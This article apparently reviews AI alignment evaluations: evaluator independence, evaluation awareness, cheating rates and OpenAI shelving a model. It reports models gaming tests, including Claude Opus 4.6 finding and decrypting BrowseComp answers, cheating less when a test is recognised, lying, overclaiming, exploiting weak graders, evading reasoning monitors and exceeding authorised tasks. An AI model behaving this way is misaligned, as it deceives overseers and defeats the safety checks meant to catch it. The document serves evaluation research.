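Some of the companies that Gray Swan ranks are also its customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have the seven best reward hacking scores. Google is a customer too, and one of its models came last, so simple favouritism is an unlikely explanation. A more plausible worry is that customers learn from the paid tests what Gray Swan looks for and train their next models accordingly. On 2 December, Gray Swan also added prompt-injection results for what appears to be its own product, a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super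 VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet".

Gray Swan publishes an independence policy alongside its methods. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* includes funding figures that outsiders can check. Transluce took no money directly from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from donations out of the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6% from donations out of those of OpenAI employees. Transluce promises to disclose whether a developer paid for an evaluation, and reports that none has so far. Its policy follows AEF-1, a standard that requires outside evaluators to publish their rules on conflicts of interest.

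Testers who take no payment may still depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. In exchange, METR received extensive access, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version alongside the final one. METR still reported a record rate of cheating, but readers can't know whether the summary would have included more without the approval requirement.

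### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. One danger is that the model uses this knowledge to get a better score. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 had struggled with a question from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model began to suspect that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and then found and decrypted the answers.

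A model might also behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use. If a is the share of test runs in which it recognises the test, then

measured cheating rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware.

A low overall rate of cheating in tests is compatible with a much higher rate when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of test runs overall and never cheats when it recognises the test. If it recognises half of them, it cheats in 8% of the rest. If it recognises 90%, it cheats in 40% of the rest. Its rate in ordinary work could be different again, because the tests that are easiest to recognise may also be the ones most likely to elicit cheating.

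For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's judge gave 43% of the audit transcripts a score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Taken literally, these scores mean that awareness of the test influenced a real choice in those transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the choices changed. The objection is fair. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test would make the safety results look too good, while one that becomes careless because nothing seems real would make them look too bad, and both could score 43%.

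There is a little direct evidence on the size of the effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Fable 5.2 in a honeypot environment with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the model's cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line may also have acted as a warning, since an agent told that its behaviour is being measured could take this as a hint about what the user wants, whether or not it would have recognised the test by itself.

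On a benchmark made up mostly of honeypots, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming task, and overall it seemed to lie, overclaim and take advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that holds up, Fable 5.2 has mainly become better at avoiding planted loopholes, and researchers who test with them will overestimate its honesty. Gray Swan gave the two models the same score.

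OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz writes that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it. One of OpenAI's measures, "verbalized metagaming", counts cases where a model discusses in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. This measure misses awareness that the model doesn't put in writing, which Anthropic's internal readings might catch. In some tests, OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so its written reasoning may be becoming less informative.

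The 0.8% figure still has some value as evidence. Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9% still shows that it cheats readily, since a model that behaved better when tested would be unlikely to cheat in half its tests. Evaluation awareness mostly weakens good scores, so the models with the best scores need the most supporting evidence.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, so shelving Astra is evidence that its tests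 can now stop a release.

It is less clear what standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later with alignment results much like those of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that a new model has to be roughly as well aligned as the last one released. Mowshowitz argues that this isn't enough, because as models get better at recognising tests and take on harder work, an unchanged score means that safety is not keeping up. OpenAI could partly clarify the standard by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores next to those of the models it did release, which would let outsiders see how bad a result has to be to stop a launch.

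### What would make results comparable

Two cheating rates are comparable only if the testers used the same scenarios, software, system prompt and definition of cheating. Comparing jailbreak results also requires the same safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products still share one underlying model, so a jailbreak that works on Mythos may fail on Fable only because of Fable's extra safeguards.

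Testers could publish the results and number of runs for each scenario, the judge's error rates, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. They could also run every scenario with and without a line identifying it as a test, as peralice did with one scenario, to get a rough idea of how much the model's good behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested.

Testers need to replace private tests from time to time because developers learn what is in them. When they do, they should also run an older model on the new version. If the older model cheated in 3% of runs on the old scenarios but cheats in 6% on the revised ones, a new model that cheats in 4% of runs on the revised scenarios is an improvement, even though 4% is higher than the older model's original score.
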